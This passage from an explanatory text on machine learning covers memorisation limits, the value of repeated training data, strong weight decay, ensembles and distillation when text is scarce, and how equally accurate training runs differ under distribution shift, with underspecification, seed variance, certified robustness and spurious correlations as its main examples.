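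At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model with 8 billion parameters could store 29 billion bits, or about 0.002 bits for each of its training tokens. Encoding ordinary text takes a few bits per token even with a very good model, so this one could have memorised less than a thousandth of its training text. Morris and colleagues also tried to use a model's loss on a passage to tell whether it was in the training data. Their fitted law predicts that this fails for the average passage once a model is trained on 100 or more tokens per parameter. They had removed duplicates from the data, so the prediction doesn't cover passages that occur many times.

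### What repeated text is worth

In 2023, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that training on the same text for up to four epochs was almost as good as training on fresh text. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, show that the number depends on how much text the model has for its size. They compared repeated runs with runs of the same length on fresh text, and found that repetition raised the loss by about

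0.0203·z^1.07 bits per byte of text

where z is the number of extra epochs divided by the number of unique tokens per parameter. Five epochs over 20 unique tokens per parameter give z = 4/20 = 0.2 and an extra loss of 0.004. With 2 unique tokens per parameter, z is 2 and the extra loss is 0.043, about twelve times as much. When the amount of text stayed fixed, the best number of epochs therefore fell with model size, from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion.

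Repeating training text can waste computing power and even make the model worse. In about a quarter of the cases where Chai and Xiong could make the comparison, the repeated run ended with a higher loss than a single epoch over the same text.

Lovelace and colleagues add a similar penalty to the Chinchilla law and conclude that, with plenty of computing power, a larger model trained for fewer epochs is better. They tested this by using different laws to choose models for 500 million unique tokens and the same computing budget, then training those models. The Chinchilla law, which treats repeated tokens as fresh, gave 700 million parameters and ten epochs, while their own law gave 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs. The larger model predicted new text better, with a perplexity of 17.73 against 20.44. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options that would make the next token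 as hard to predict. Chai and Xiong's fitted law gives a best size of 164 million parameters for the same amount of text. Their grid stopped at 361 million, and the two groups used different text and training settings, so the best size for a given amount of text remains unsettled.

### Thirty times the usual weight decay

Kim and colleagues studied how good a model can get when text is scarce and computing power is unlimited. They trained models with 150 million, 300 million, 600 million and 1.4 billion parameters on 200 million tokens of web text. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model trained on this much text should have only 10 million parameters, so the largest model was 140 times the recommended size, with seven parameters per token. If each token takes five bits, the training set comes to about a billion bits, and the three larger models could have stored all of it at 3.6 bits per parameter.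 This estimate is rough because Morris and colleagues measured the 3.6-bit figure on much smaller models.

With the usual weight decay of 0.1, training the 300-million-parameter model for more epochs kept lowering its training loss, but after a point its loss on held-out text rose. Using larger models hardly helped. Even with the learning rate and number of epochs tuned for each size, the 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than the 600-million-parameter one. This may be partly because the larger model had an unusual shape, with only 16 layers compared with the smaller model's 24. Kim and colleagues noticed this late and doubt that it matters much.

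They then tuned weight decay as well.

| Parameters | Parameters per token | Best weight decay | Best number of epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.75 | 0.8 | 16 |
| 300 million | 1.5 | 1.6 | 16 |
| 600 million | 3 | 3.2 | 8 |
| 1.4 billion | 7 | 3.2 | 8 |

At a learning rate of 0.001, a weight decay of 3.2 shrinks every parameter by 0.32% per step, compared with 0.01% for the usual setting. With these values the loss fell steadily as the models grew, much as a well-tuned penalty removes the error peak in regression. It followed the law

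loss = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

with N in billions. For N = 0.3 this gives 3.60, close to the measured 3.57, and for N = 1.4 it gives 3.47. An infinitely large model would reach 3.43, so by this law the 1.4-billion model already has nearly all the benefit of size. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 3.43 corresponds to a choice among 31 equally likely tokens, and the 3.75 of the best model with standard weight decay to a choice among 43.

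Tuning has to be done separately for each model size. When Kim and colleagues used the smallest model's best weight decay at every size, the loss no longer fell steadily as the models grew. A developer who skipped this tuning could easily conclude that large models are bad at learning from little text.

Other groups have since confirmed the effect. Lovelace and colleagues found that a weight decay of 1.0 reduced their overfitting penalty by about 70%. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained a 257-million model on 100 million tokens, and strong weight decay lowered its loss from 3.88 to 3.42. It also largely explained an earlier finding that diffusion language models, which learn to fill in masked tokens, do better than ordinary ones when text is scarce. With weak weight decay the diffusion model was ahead, at 3.60 against 3.88. With strong weight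 decay it reached 3.48, about level with the ordinary model. (The diffusion figures are upper bounds on the true loss, so small differences mean little.)

Xu and colleagues got a further gain by also training the ordinary model to predict the next token from text with random gaps. This lowered the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model from 3.347 to 3.317, and they estimate that such gains are equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much text. The model's accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, rose from 45% to 55%, but guessing would get 50%.

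### Why several small models beat a large one

Kim and colleagues trained several 300-million-parameter models that differed only in random seed and combined their predictions, instead of training one larger model. They predicted that a single model of infinite size would reach a loss of 3.43. Combining three models was enough to get below that, and the loss approached 3.34 as the number of models grew.

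The best settings for a single model are not the best for a member of an ensemble. With twice as many epochs and half the weight decay, each member overfitted more, but the ensemble's limiting loss fell to 3.27. A single model trained this way had a loss of 3.71, compared with 3.57 for the best single model, yet an ensemble of eight reached 3.32.

The way the models are combined explains this gain. For each possible next token, the ensemble takes the geometric mean of the members' probabilities, then divides it by the sum Z of these means so that the results add up to 1. Suppose there are two models and three possible tokens.

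| Next token | Model 1 | Model 2 | Geometric mean | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "river" (correct) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| "road" | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| "wall" | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.26 |

The two models prefer different wrong tokens, so the ensemble gets the answer right. Here Z is 0.85. In general, the ensemble's loss is the average loss of its members plus ln Z. Z equals 1 if the members agree completely and is smaller the more they disagree, so an ensemble of identical models gains nothing. If all eight 300-million-parameter models had a loss of about 3.71, the entire 0.39 improvement came from their disagreements. They had the same architecture and training text and nearly the same loss, but they were clearly different functions.

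Kim and colleagues explain the gain with a theory that Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li proposed for classifiers. The theory applies when any one of several features of the data would be enough to get most training examples right. A single network tends to learn one of these features, which leaves little error from which to learn the others. Networks with different seeds may learn different features, so together they cover more. On this account, each run misses patterns in its training text that another run would have learned.

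A control experiment supports the emphasis on separate runs. When Kim and colleagues trained ten networks jointly as one big model, its loss was only 0.02 better than a single network's, so the benefit doesn't come from the extra parameters. But nobody has identified the features that the separate language models learned. A simpler possible explanation is that averaging cancels the partly random errors of overfitted models, as voting did for image networks near the interpolation threshold. Both effects could be at work, and the loss alone can't distinguish them.

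Averaging the parameters of the separate models, instead of their predictions, produced a model that scored close to random guessing on benchmarks. A possible reason is that separately trained networks can have their hidden units in different orders, so averaging would combine unrelated units.

### Compressing an ensemble into one model

An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much compute to run as one. Kim and colleagues avoided this with distillation, in which a new model learns from the output of an existing one. They generated text with the eight models, which had 2.4 billion parameters in total, and trained a new 300-million-parameter model on one part real to nine parts generated text. Its loss was 3.36, so it kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage over the best single 300-million-parameter model.

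The student also did better than the 3.43 predicted for an infinitely large model trained on the real text alone. A network with 300 million parameters can therefore represent a much better function than ordinary training on 200 million tokens produces.

Even a single model can serve as the teacher. A 300-million-parameter model with a loss of 3.71 produced a student of the same size with a loss of 3.44 when half of the student's training tokens came from real text. With no real text, the student's loss was 4.07. Allen-Zhu and Li interpret self-distillation as an implicit ensemble, because the student combines what the teacher learned with what it learns from its own random initialisation.

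Researchers are also looking for ways to get these benefits with less compute. *q0* (2026) replaces the separately trained models with snapshots from a single training run. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) joins several generated versions of each document into one long text and combines this method with ensembles.

### How much text the methods save

Kim and colleagues expressed the gains as the number of tokens the standard method would need to match a given result. They estimated this number by training standard models on up to 1.6 billion tokens and fitting a curve to the best losses.

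| Method, with 200 million tokens | Predicted limit of the loss | Text saved at the limit | Text saved by the best model or ensemble they trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong weight decay | 3.43 | 2.29-fold | 2.09-fold |
| Ensembles, with the size and number of members both growing | 3.17 | 5.17-fold | 3.75-fold |

The last column is more reliable than the one before it. The law for a single model has three constants fitted to only four data points. The limit of 3.17 is extrapolated from the estimated limits for four sizes of ensemble member, which are themselves extrapolations. The single-model limit varied by at most 0.02 across three seeds, but Kim and colleagues didn't test the combined limit across seeds, and they advise taking all the limits "with a grain of salt".

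They also predict that the savings will persist with more text, because the fitted curves for the different methods have similar shapes. Their largest data set was about a ten-thousandth of the 15 trillion tokens mentioned above, so the prediction is a long extrapolation.

Nearly all these comparisons are in-distribution tests, using the loss on held-out text from the same web collection. Kim and colleagues also ran three question-answering benchmarks after choosing their methods, and the best ensemble scored about nine percentage points higher than the best model with standard weight decay.

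They also continued the training of an existing 3-billion-parameter model on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models reached an average accuracy of 40.6% on mathematics tests after training on 4 billion unique tokens, while a single model trained on the full 73 billion reached 39.2%. Kim and colleagues describe this as a 17.5-fold reduction in data. The comparison favours the ensemble, because its members used a smaller batch size than the model trained on 73 billion tokens. In the runs on 4 billion tokens, the smaller batch size alone had raised accuracy from 30.6% to 34.5%. Strong weight decay, which had helped a lot when training from scratch, made no useful difference here.

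## Identical training runs that behave differently in deployment

The language models in Kim and colleagues' ensembles had nearly the same loss on held-out text, but they disagreed often enough for the ensemble to outperform every member. Such disagreements are useful to a developer who can combine several models, but they are a problem for someone who deploys a single model on a different kind of data and gets whichever version training happened to produce. D'Amour and colleagues studied this problem by retraining models for image recognition, medicine and language. In most cases they changed only the random seed, the number that determines the chance elements of training, such as the starting parameters and the order of the data.

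### What underspecification means

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models with about the same in-distribution test score. Overparametrisation concerns the fit to the training data, whereas underspecification is the freedom that remains after the held-out examples have ruled out the worse fits. (Statisticians call a set of equally good models a Rashomon set, and often use the idea to study how such models treat individual people.)

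A procedure can be underspecified even if the model has very few parameters. In the two-parameter epidemic model, early case numbers left the peak undetermined, and they leave the total number of infections undetermined too. A transmission rate β of 0.3 with D = 10 infectious days and a rate of 0.7 with two infectious days both give early growth of 0.2 per day. At the start, though, each patient infects β·D others, which is 3 for the ten-day disease and 1.4 for the two-day disease. The share z of the population that eventually catches the disease satisfies

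z = 1 − e^(−β·D·z)

so it is about 94% for the ten-day disease and 51% for the two-day disease.

D'Amour and colleagues also found that the range of forecasts changed when they drew the starting values of D from a different distribution. The spread across repeated runs therefore depends on how the modeller chose the starting points, so even this spread is not a neutral measure of uncertainty.

### Structural and underspecified failures

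In a structural failure, every model with the best possible score on the available data has to rely on a cue that fails in use. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they judged to be cancerous. If the doctors used information that the photograph doesn't contain, the ink improves predictions on any test set collected in the same way, so all the best-scoring models use it. The ink would be missing in deployment, because the model is supposed to contribute to the doctor's judgement before any ink is drawn.

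In an underspecified failure, some of the models that score equally well in testing have the fault and others don't. Suppose almost every dog in a set of photographs stands on grass. A network that recognises dogs by their shape and one that recognises them by the grass would get nearly the same test score, because the photographs include too few dogs on carpets and cats on lawns to separate the two scores. A network can score highly using shape alone, but training may produce one that relies on the grass.

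The distinction affects whether a remedy lowers the model's in-distribution score. Hiding the ink from the skin model does, but the dog classifier can be made to ignore grass without necessarily lowering its score.

Retraining can help to distinguish structural faults, which should appear in every good run, from underspecified faults, which may vary from run to run. But a fault that appears in every run may still come from underspecification, because training may have an inductive bias that leads to the same bad solution each time, just as gradient descent from zero always returns the minimum-norm solution. For this reason, D'Amour and colleagues say that their experiments underestimate underspecification.

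### A small shift that triples one model's error

D'Amour and colleagues showed theoretically how equally good models can have different weaknesses. They analysed a random-feature network, in which the hidden weights keep their random starting values, like the one in Belkin and colleagues' double descent experiment. When the numbers of inputs, hidden units and examples grow in proportion, two independent draws of the hidden weights give models with the same in-distribution error, but their predictions differ almost as much as that error allows.

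For each of these models, some small constant shift of the inputs greatly raises that model's error but hardly affects an independently drawn model. In simulations with 80 inputs, the targeted model's error roughly tripled.

A simpler case shows why this is possible. Suppose model A predicts the correct value plus x1, and model B predicts the correct value plus x2. On ordinary data, x1 and x2 each have mean 0 and variance 1, so both models have a mean squared error of 1. Adding 1.41 to every x1 raises A's error to 1 + 1.41² = 3 and leaves B's at 1. If there are 80 inputs of this scale, a typical input vector has a length of about 9, so the shift is small in comparison.

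This result requires whoever chooses the shift to know the model's hidden weights. Changes in data caused by a new hospital or camera aren't tailored to a particular network, so experiments are needed to determine whether such ordinary changes also make equally good models perform differently.

### Stress tests and the retraining protocol

A stress test checks a required behaviour that the in-distribution test doesn't reveal. D'Amour and colleagues use three kinds:

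- A stratified test splits the ordinary test set into groups, such as skin types, and compares the model's scores on them. The highest error in any group is the worst-group error.
- A shifted test measures the average score on data that differ from the training data in a known way, for example photographs with artificial snow.
- A contrastive test changes one feature of an input and checks whether the output changes when it shouldn't. It can show patterns that an average score hides.

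They first train the same model several times with different seeds and confirm that the in-distribution scores are nearly equal. They then run the stress tests and measure how much the scores vary between runs. A low average stress-test score alone isn't evidence of underspecification, because every run might fail in the same way.

A large spread in stress-test scores isn't enough either. The researchers also check whether the in-distribution score predicts the stress-test score. If it does, a developer could pick the run with the best in-distribution score. Finally, they check whether the runs differ systematically or only by chance because the test set is small.

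### Image classifiers under corruption

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet with different seeds. They also fine-tuned a much larger network, BiT, 30 times from a single version pre-trained on JFT-300M, a data set of 300 million images. The BiT runs differed in their seeds and in how the researchers drew the starting values for fine-tuning.

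ImageNet-C contains corrupted copies of the ImageNet test photographs, and the results here are for the strongest level of corruption. ObjectNet contains new photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives the average accuracy and, in brackets, the standard deviation between runs in percentage points.

| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% (0.11) | 86.2% (0.09) |
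| Brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Pixelation | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

For ResNet-50, the spread on pixelated images was about 22 times the spread on ordinary ones. Chance errors on individual images can't explain such a large spread. If each run's errors were independent across images, the standard deviation on a 50,000-image test would be at most 0.5/√50,000, or 0.22 percentage points. The spread on pixelated images was more than ten times that limit.

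For both networks, a run's ordinary accuracy did not reliably predict its accuracy on the corrupted images, as the correlations were too weak to distinguish from zero. The problem remained in BiT despite its larger pre-training dataset. Across runs, its accuracy on the contrast test varied about 20 times as much as its ordinary accuracy.

Pixelation lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 56 points on average. Even a run two standard deviations above the mean would get only about 24.5% right, so choosing a better seed can't recover most of the lost accuracy. BiT's far higher average shows that a different network and more data can help a great deal.

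The ObjectNet results are weaker evidence. The spread between runs was larger than chance would predict (p = 0.002 for ResNet-50), but only two to five times the spread on the matching ImageNet classes. BiT runs with better ordinary scores also tended to do better on ObjectNet (rank correlation 0.47).

Two ResNet-50 runs with different seeds gave different answers on 16.0% of the ImageNet photographs and 50.9% of the ObjectNet photographs. Models that make more errors have more opportunities to disagree. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports that disagreement between two seeds closely follows their in-distribution error if the ensemble is well calibrated. Here, disagreement was about two-thirds of the error rate on both test sets (24.1% error on ImageNet and 74.1% on ObjectNet). The higher disagreement on ObjectNet therefore mostly reflects how hard that test set is, although the answer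 still depends on the seed for about half of its photographs.

### Medical images

The medical experiments used much smaller test sets, so chance affects their results more. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of a network to detect diabetic eye disease, using retinal photographs from the United States and India. The copies differed only in the random starting values for fine-tuning. The stress test used photographs from a type of camera not represented in the training data.

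A model's AUC is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen diseased eye above a randomly chosen healthy one. AUC varied more between models on images from the new camera than on the standard test set. Some extra variation was likely because the new-camera set had only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the standard set. But a test that accounted for the different sizes still found a statistically significant difference in variation (p = 0.007).

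Two of the runs also differed in calibration, which is how closely the predicted risk matches the actual share of diseased eyes. Their calibration curves were almost identical for the four familiar cameras but clearly different for the new one. A clinic that refers patients above a fixed risk threshold could therefore refer different patients depending on which model it used, even though the standard test did not distinguish the two.

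The evidence on skin conditions is less convincing. Ten copies of a skin classifier varied more within some skin types on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale than they did overall. D'Amour and colleagues compared this with the variation in randomly chosen groups of the same sizes.

| Skin type | Test images | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| II | 437 | 0.29 |
| III | 2,619 | 0.54 |
| IV | 798 | 0.03 |
| V | 109 | 0.42 |

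Only skin type IV stands out. Even if there were no real effects, four independent tests would have an 11% chance of producing at least one p-value of 0.03 or lower. D'Amour and colleagues call the result exploratory, and it does not establish that the seed affects fairness between skin types in this model.

### Gender associations in BERT

The language experiments used BERT, a language model that developers usually adapt to a task by fine-tuning. D'Amour and colleagues pre-trained five copies of the 340-million-parameter version with different seeds and fine-tuned each copy 20 times for each task, which gave 100 models per task.

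One task was to rate how similar two sentences are. For the stress test, the researchers compared "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and with "a man is walking", and subtracted the second similarity score from the first. They repeated this for many professions and correlated these differences with the share of women in each profession in the United States. A model without gender associations would have a difference of about zero for every profession.

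The correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the 100 models, so real employment figures accounted for about 9% of the variation between professions in one model and 49% in another (the squares of the correlations). The models' accuracy on the task, measured by correlation with human ratings, ranged only from 0.87 to 0.90 and was a poor guide to the strength of the gender association.

On a second task, working out which person a pronoun refers to, the correlations ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across seeds. This range is about as wide as the 0.31 to 0.55 that earlier researchers found across different types of system.

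Models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained copy tended to have similar associations, especially on the pronoun task. A model built from one published copy of BERT may therefore inherit that copy's associations, and a developer who repeats only the fine-tuning would underestimate how much the results can vary. Five pre-training runs are few, but enough to show that the pre-training seed can matter.

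D'Amour and colleagues found a similar pattern on a third task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 models had accuracies between 83.4% and 84.4% on the standard test, but their accuracies varied much more on most of a dozen stress tests, which added difficulties such as spelling errors or irrelevant phrases. The model that did best on one stress test was often not the best on another. A stress-test result for a single BERT model is therefore weaker evidence about BERT in general than about that copy.

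### Predictions from hospital records

In the last case study, D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 models to predict whether a patient would develop acute kidney injury within the next 48 hours. They used the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs and trained five seeds for each of three types of recurrent unit. Differences across all 15 models may therefore come from the type of unit as well as the seed.

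Hospital records reflect both a patient's health and the hospital's routines. Staff usually measure creatinine, a sign of kidney function, in the morning. They also order tests at other times for patients who worry them, often as part of a smaller panel. A model can use the timing of a test to predict risk, but this may not work at a hospital with a different routine.

The researchers moved each patient's records to a different time of day and, in a second version, also removed blood tests that weren't directly relevant to the diagnosis. If a model relied only on the patient's physiology, its predictions should change only slightly, because kidney function varies over the day and the removed tests contain some medical information. Performance fell in both versions and varied more between models, especially in the second.

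Two of the models had the same type of unit and differed only in their random seed. The changes affected one model's predicted risks far more than the other's. Both models changed some of their decisions about whether a patient was at risk, but mostly for different patients or at different times. A hospital could not detect these differences from the in-distribution scores.

### Accuracy on the line

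In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) evaluated more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour rules to large networks. They found that accuracy on shifted data can often be predicted almost exactly from in-distribution accuracy, which seems to contradict the case studies. The table gives R², the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that a straight line explains.

| Shift | Models | R² |
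|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to a newly collected version | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet to a newly collected version | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 to images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| Satellite photographs to later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras to new cameras, pre-trained models | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras to new cameras, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

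The line appears when accuracies are plotted on a probit scale, which converts each accuracy into the number of standard deviations from the mean below which that share of a normal distribution lies. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. If the line passes through the origin with a slope of 0.7, a model with 97.7% accuracy on ordinary data has a probit value of 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 on the shifted data, which converts back to an accuracy of 91.9%.

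Miller and colleagues explain the line with a simple model. Two classes have averages μ and −μ, with equal noise of standard deviation σ around them in every direction. A linear classifier with weights w is right with probability

Φ(w·μ/(σ·|w|))

The shift multiplies μ by a, multiplies the noise by c, and moves the class averages some distance b in a random direction u, which has length 1. The accuracy becomes

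Φ((a/c)·[w·μ/(σ·|w|)] + (b/(c·σ))·[w·u/|w|])

The first bracket is the old accuracy on the probit scale, so a/c is the slope of the line. The second bracket depends on the angle between the classifier's weights and the shift. With d inputs, it is typically of order 1/√d, because a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any fixed direction when d is large. This term is then negligible, so all the classifiers lie close to one line.

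This explanation fails if someone chooses u knowing w, as D'Amour and colleagues did in their network with random features. Both theoretical results concern small shifts of the average input. A shift in a random direction affects all models in much the same way, but a shift aimed at one model can harm that model without harming the others.

The experimental results are also compatible, because Miller and colleagues compared models with very different accuracies, while D'Amour and colleagues compared runs with almost the same accuracy. If shifted accuracy has a standard deviation of 15 points across a large collection of models, an R² of 0.99 still leaves a standard deviation of 1.5 points around the line, which is large compared with the differences between most seeds. A developer can use the line to judge whether a much more accurate model is likely to do better on shifted data, but not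 to rank 50 runs with the same score.

Miller and colleagues also found shifts where in-distribution accuracy did not reliably predict accuracy on the new data. On tissue slides from several hospitals, models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% at an unseen hospital. The variation remained after they averaged ten runs of each model, so differences other than the seed also contributed. Strong data augmentation reduced the variation but did not remove it. For CIFAR-10 images with random noise added to each pixel, the linear fit between the two accuracies had an R² of only 0.44. This rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the original images.

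Accuracy on shifted data can even fall as in-distribution accuracy rises. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data and irrelevant "nuisance" features can cause this reversal. For linear classifiers, they proved conditions under which the error on shifted data must be large.

The earlier example of benign overfitting shows how irrelevant features can become harmful. The linear model fitted its label noise using 10,000 features that hardly varied, so they added an error of only 0.01 times the noise variance to its predictions. If new equipment raised the variance of those features a hundredfold, this error would grow to the full noise variance, even though the model and its in-distribution score had not changed.

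Accuracy on the line therefore holds for only some shifts, and a developer has to confirm that it holds for a particular shift before relying on it. The 2021 results may also not apply to the large pre-trained models in use in 2026. Fine-tuned models followed the usual line for the new CIFAR-10 images and the satellite photographs, but a different one for the wildlife cameras. Models that had never trained on CIFAR-10 did not follow the usual line on the new CIFAR-10 images.

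### How much of the variation is test-set noise

Runs with different test scores may be equally good. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained a small ResNet 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, for 64 epochs each, changing only the seed. Test accuracy averaged 94.42%, but the luckiest runs got above 95%, with over 10% fewer errors than average.

Jordan split the 10,000 test images in half to check whether the runs with the highest scores were better or just lucky. The quarter of runs that scored best on one half scored only 0.02 percentage points above average on the other, so picking the run with the highest test score would barely improve accuracy on new images.

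The errors on different images were nearly independent. For example, 36.2% of the runs classified one image correctly, and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the errors were independent, 21.97% of the runs would classify both correctly, and 21.83% did.

This makes it possible to estimate how much the runs really differ. Independent errors on 10,000 images would produce a standard deviation of 0.145 points between test scores, compared with the measured 0.149. Subtracting the variances gives

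√(0.149² − 0.145²) ≈ 0.034

which is close to Jordan's more precise estimate of 0.033. This is the standard deviation in true accuracy, the accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images.

For two-class problems, a simple formula predicts the noise. Suppose a share q of all runs assigns an image to class 1. Jordan assumes that a share q of such images really belongs to class 1, which is approximately true of trained networks. A random run is then wrong with probability 2q(1 − q). The variance of its answer on one image is q(1 − q), or half the error rate. If the runs have equal true accuracy, the variance of the test score is therefore about

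error rate / (2n)

for n test images. With an error rate of 10%, the standard deviation is 0.37 points for 3,712 images and 1.3 points for 287. Stress tests are often small, so they can show a large spread between runs even if the runs are equally good.

D'Amour and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. The spread between their runs on the standard ImageNet test was, like Jordan's, no larger than chance would predict. Their claim is about other kinds of data, and Jordan's measurements support it. Across 1,000 ResNet-18 runs, the standard deviation in true accuracy was 0.034 percentage points on ImageNet and 0.257 on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings of the same classes. On that estimate, 50 runs would typically include two whose true accuracy on the drawings differs by more than one percentage point. Jordan found higher variance on all three shifted test sets and did not know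 why.

Fine-tuning can also produce models that really differ in accuracy without any distribution shift. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The standard deviation in true accuracy was 0.21 points for the smaller version and 2.08 for the larger. D'Amour and colleagues used the larger version, so unstable fine-tuning may cause part of the variation in their language experiments. However, the weak correlations between the ordinary and stress-test scores suggest that instability isn't the only cause.

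Training for longer doesn't necessarily make runs more alike. Jordan found that the real differences between runs nearly disappeared as training increased from 4 to 64 epochs, but in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021), the variation in CIFAR-10 scores stayed about the same from 50 to 2,000 epochs. Even with a fixed seed, changing a single bit in the starting parameters causes as much disagreement between runs as changing the seed. The 2021 paper reported this result, and Jordan reproduced it.

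### Certified robustness across seeds

Small, deliberately chosen changes to an image can make a network give a wrong answer. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that no change below a given size would alter the network's answer for a particular image. A network's certified robustness is the share of images for which the verifier finds such a proof. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026) measures how much this share depends on the seed.

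In one study, researchers trained ten small ResNets on handwritten digits and ten on photographs of Mars that may show frost, then ran a verifier on 100 test images for each network. The digit networks had an average accuracy of 99.47%, with a standard deviation of only 0.057 points. Their certified robustness to image changes of one particular size averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. For the frost networks, the standard deviation of certified robustness was between 4.9 and 11.8 points, depending on the size of the change.

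Le and Cao then repeated Jordan's test for lucky seeds by comparing each network's results on the first 50 images with its results on the other 50. On the digits, the correlation was between 0.966 and 0.989, so seeds that did well on one half also tended to do well on the other. On the frost images, it ranged from 0.311 to 0.834. With only ten networks, a correlation of 0.311 has a 95% interval from about −0.4 to 0.8, so the data hardly show whether the same is true of the frost images.

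Le and Cao doubt that Jordan's reassuring result applies to certified robustness. The digit networks support their doubt, since independent results on 100 images would give a standard deviation of at most 5 points, far below the measured 28.9. Test-set noise could still plausibly explain most of the frost results. For example, when the average certified robustness was 67.5%, independent results could produce a standard deviation of up to 4.7 points, and the measured value was 4.9.

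Le and Cao gave the verifier five minutes per image, and failing to find a proof in that time doesn't mean that a harmful change exists. Some seeds may produce networks that are harder to verify but no less robust.

Le and Cao also surveyed 11 papers that reported improvements in certified robustness without confidence intervals. The largest improvement was 9.85 points, smaller than the largest standard deviation on either of Le and Cao's data sets. This is a good reason to report results for several seeds, but it doesn't show that the improvements were due to chance, because Le and Cao trained their networks in the ordinary way, and networks trained specifically for robustness may vary less.

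### Choosing among equally good runs

A developer could train many copies and keep the one with the best stress-test score. This works only if the copies really differ on that test, which the developer can check by splitting the stress-test data in half, as Jordan did. The method would have worked for the certified robustness of the digit networks. But D'Amour and colleagues found only weak correlations between most of their language stress tests, so the chosen copy may still do badly on some other requirement.

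Combining the copies into an ensemble helps less with this problem than it did with in-distribution loss. D'Amour and colleagues point out that some of the models that do equally well in-distribution generalise poorly to new domains, so an average of all of them may do worse there than one carefully chosen model. Disagreement within an ensemble is still a useful sign that an input is unlike the training data.

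They prefer to add the missing requirement to training. This requires knowing the application, since a hospital model may need to work across years, patient groups or daily routines, and each requires a different constraint. If underspecification causes the fault, the constraint need not lower the in-distribution score. In a preliminary experiment with the kidney model, they removed the time stamps from the training data, and the new model did as well as the original on the in-distribution test.

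## Large models and rare groups in the data

A developer who knows which cases are rare but important can give them extra weight in training. This often works with small models, but Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, 2020) found that it can stop working as the model grows. The larger model then has a lower average error than the smaller one but a much higher error on the rare cases.

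The rare cases in this section are those where a shortcut fails. A shortcut, or spurious correlation, is a feature that appears with the right answer in most training examples but doesn't make that answer right, like the grass behind the dogs in the earlier example.

### Waterbirds and blond men

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds data set by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The 4,795 training images show 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. A classifier that looked only at the background would get 95% of these images right.

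The other task uses CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with 162,770 training images. The classifier has to decide whether a person's hair is blond, and the shortcut is gender. The rare group is blond men, who appear in 1,387 training images. That is only about one in fifty of the images of men, so being a man is strong evidence of not being blond.

Each combination of label and shortcut is a group, so each task has four groups. The average error weights each group by its share of the training data, much as an in-distribution test does. The worst-group error is the highest error in any group. A classifier that labelled Waterbirds images only by their background would have an average error of 5% but a worst-group error of 100%.

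In the 2020 experiments, Sagawa and colleagues weighted each example so that all four groups counted equally. A waterbird on land therefore counted 62 times as much as a landbird on land. For CelebA they trained a small ResNet at widths from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds they took features from a fixed, pre-trained network, formed up to 10,000 random combinations of them, and trained only the final weights. The table gives worst-group errors on test images.

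| Task | Best small model, extra weight | Models that fit all training data, extra weight | Any size, no extra weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6% | over 60% | over 50% |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% or more | about 44% |

The average error fell as the models grew, but the lowest worst-group error came from models too small to fit their training data. The best CelebA model by this measure had a width of 1 and misclassified 12.4% of the training examples in its worst group. The large models classified every blond man in the training set correctly but misclassified most new ones, so they had memorised the training photographs.

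The last column limits the claim, because it shows that without extra weight, models of every size did badly on the rare groups. The extra weight helped smaller models but not large ones.

### Why the shortcut is the cheaper fit

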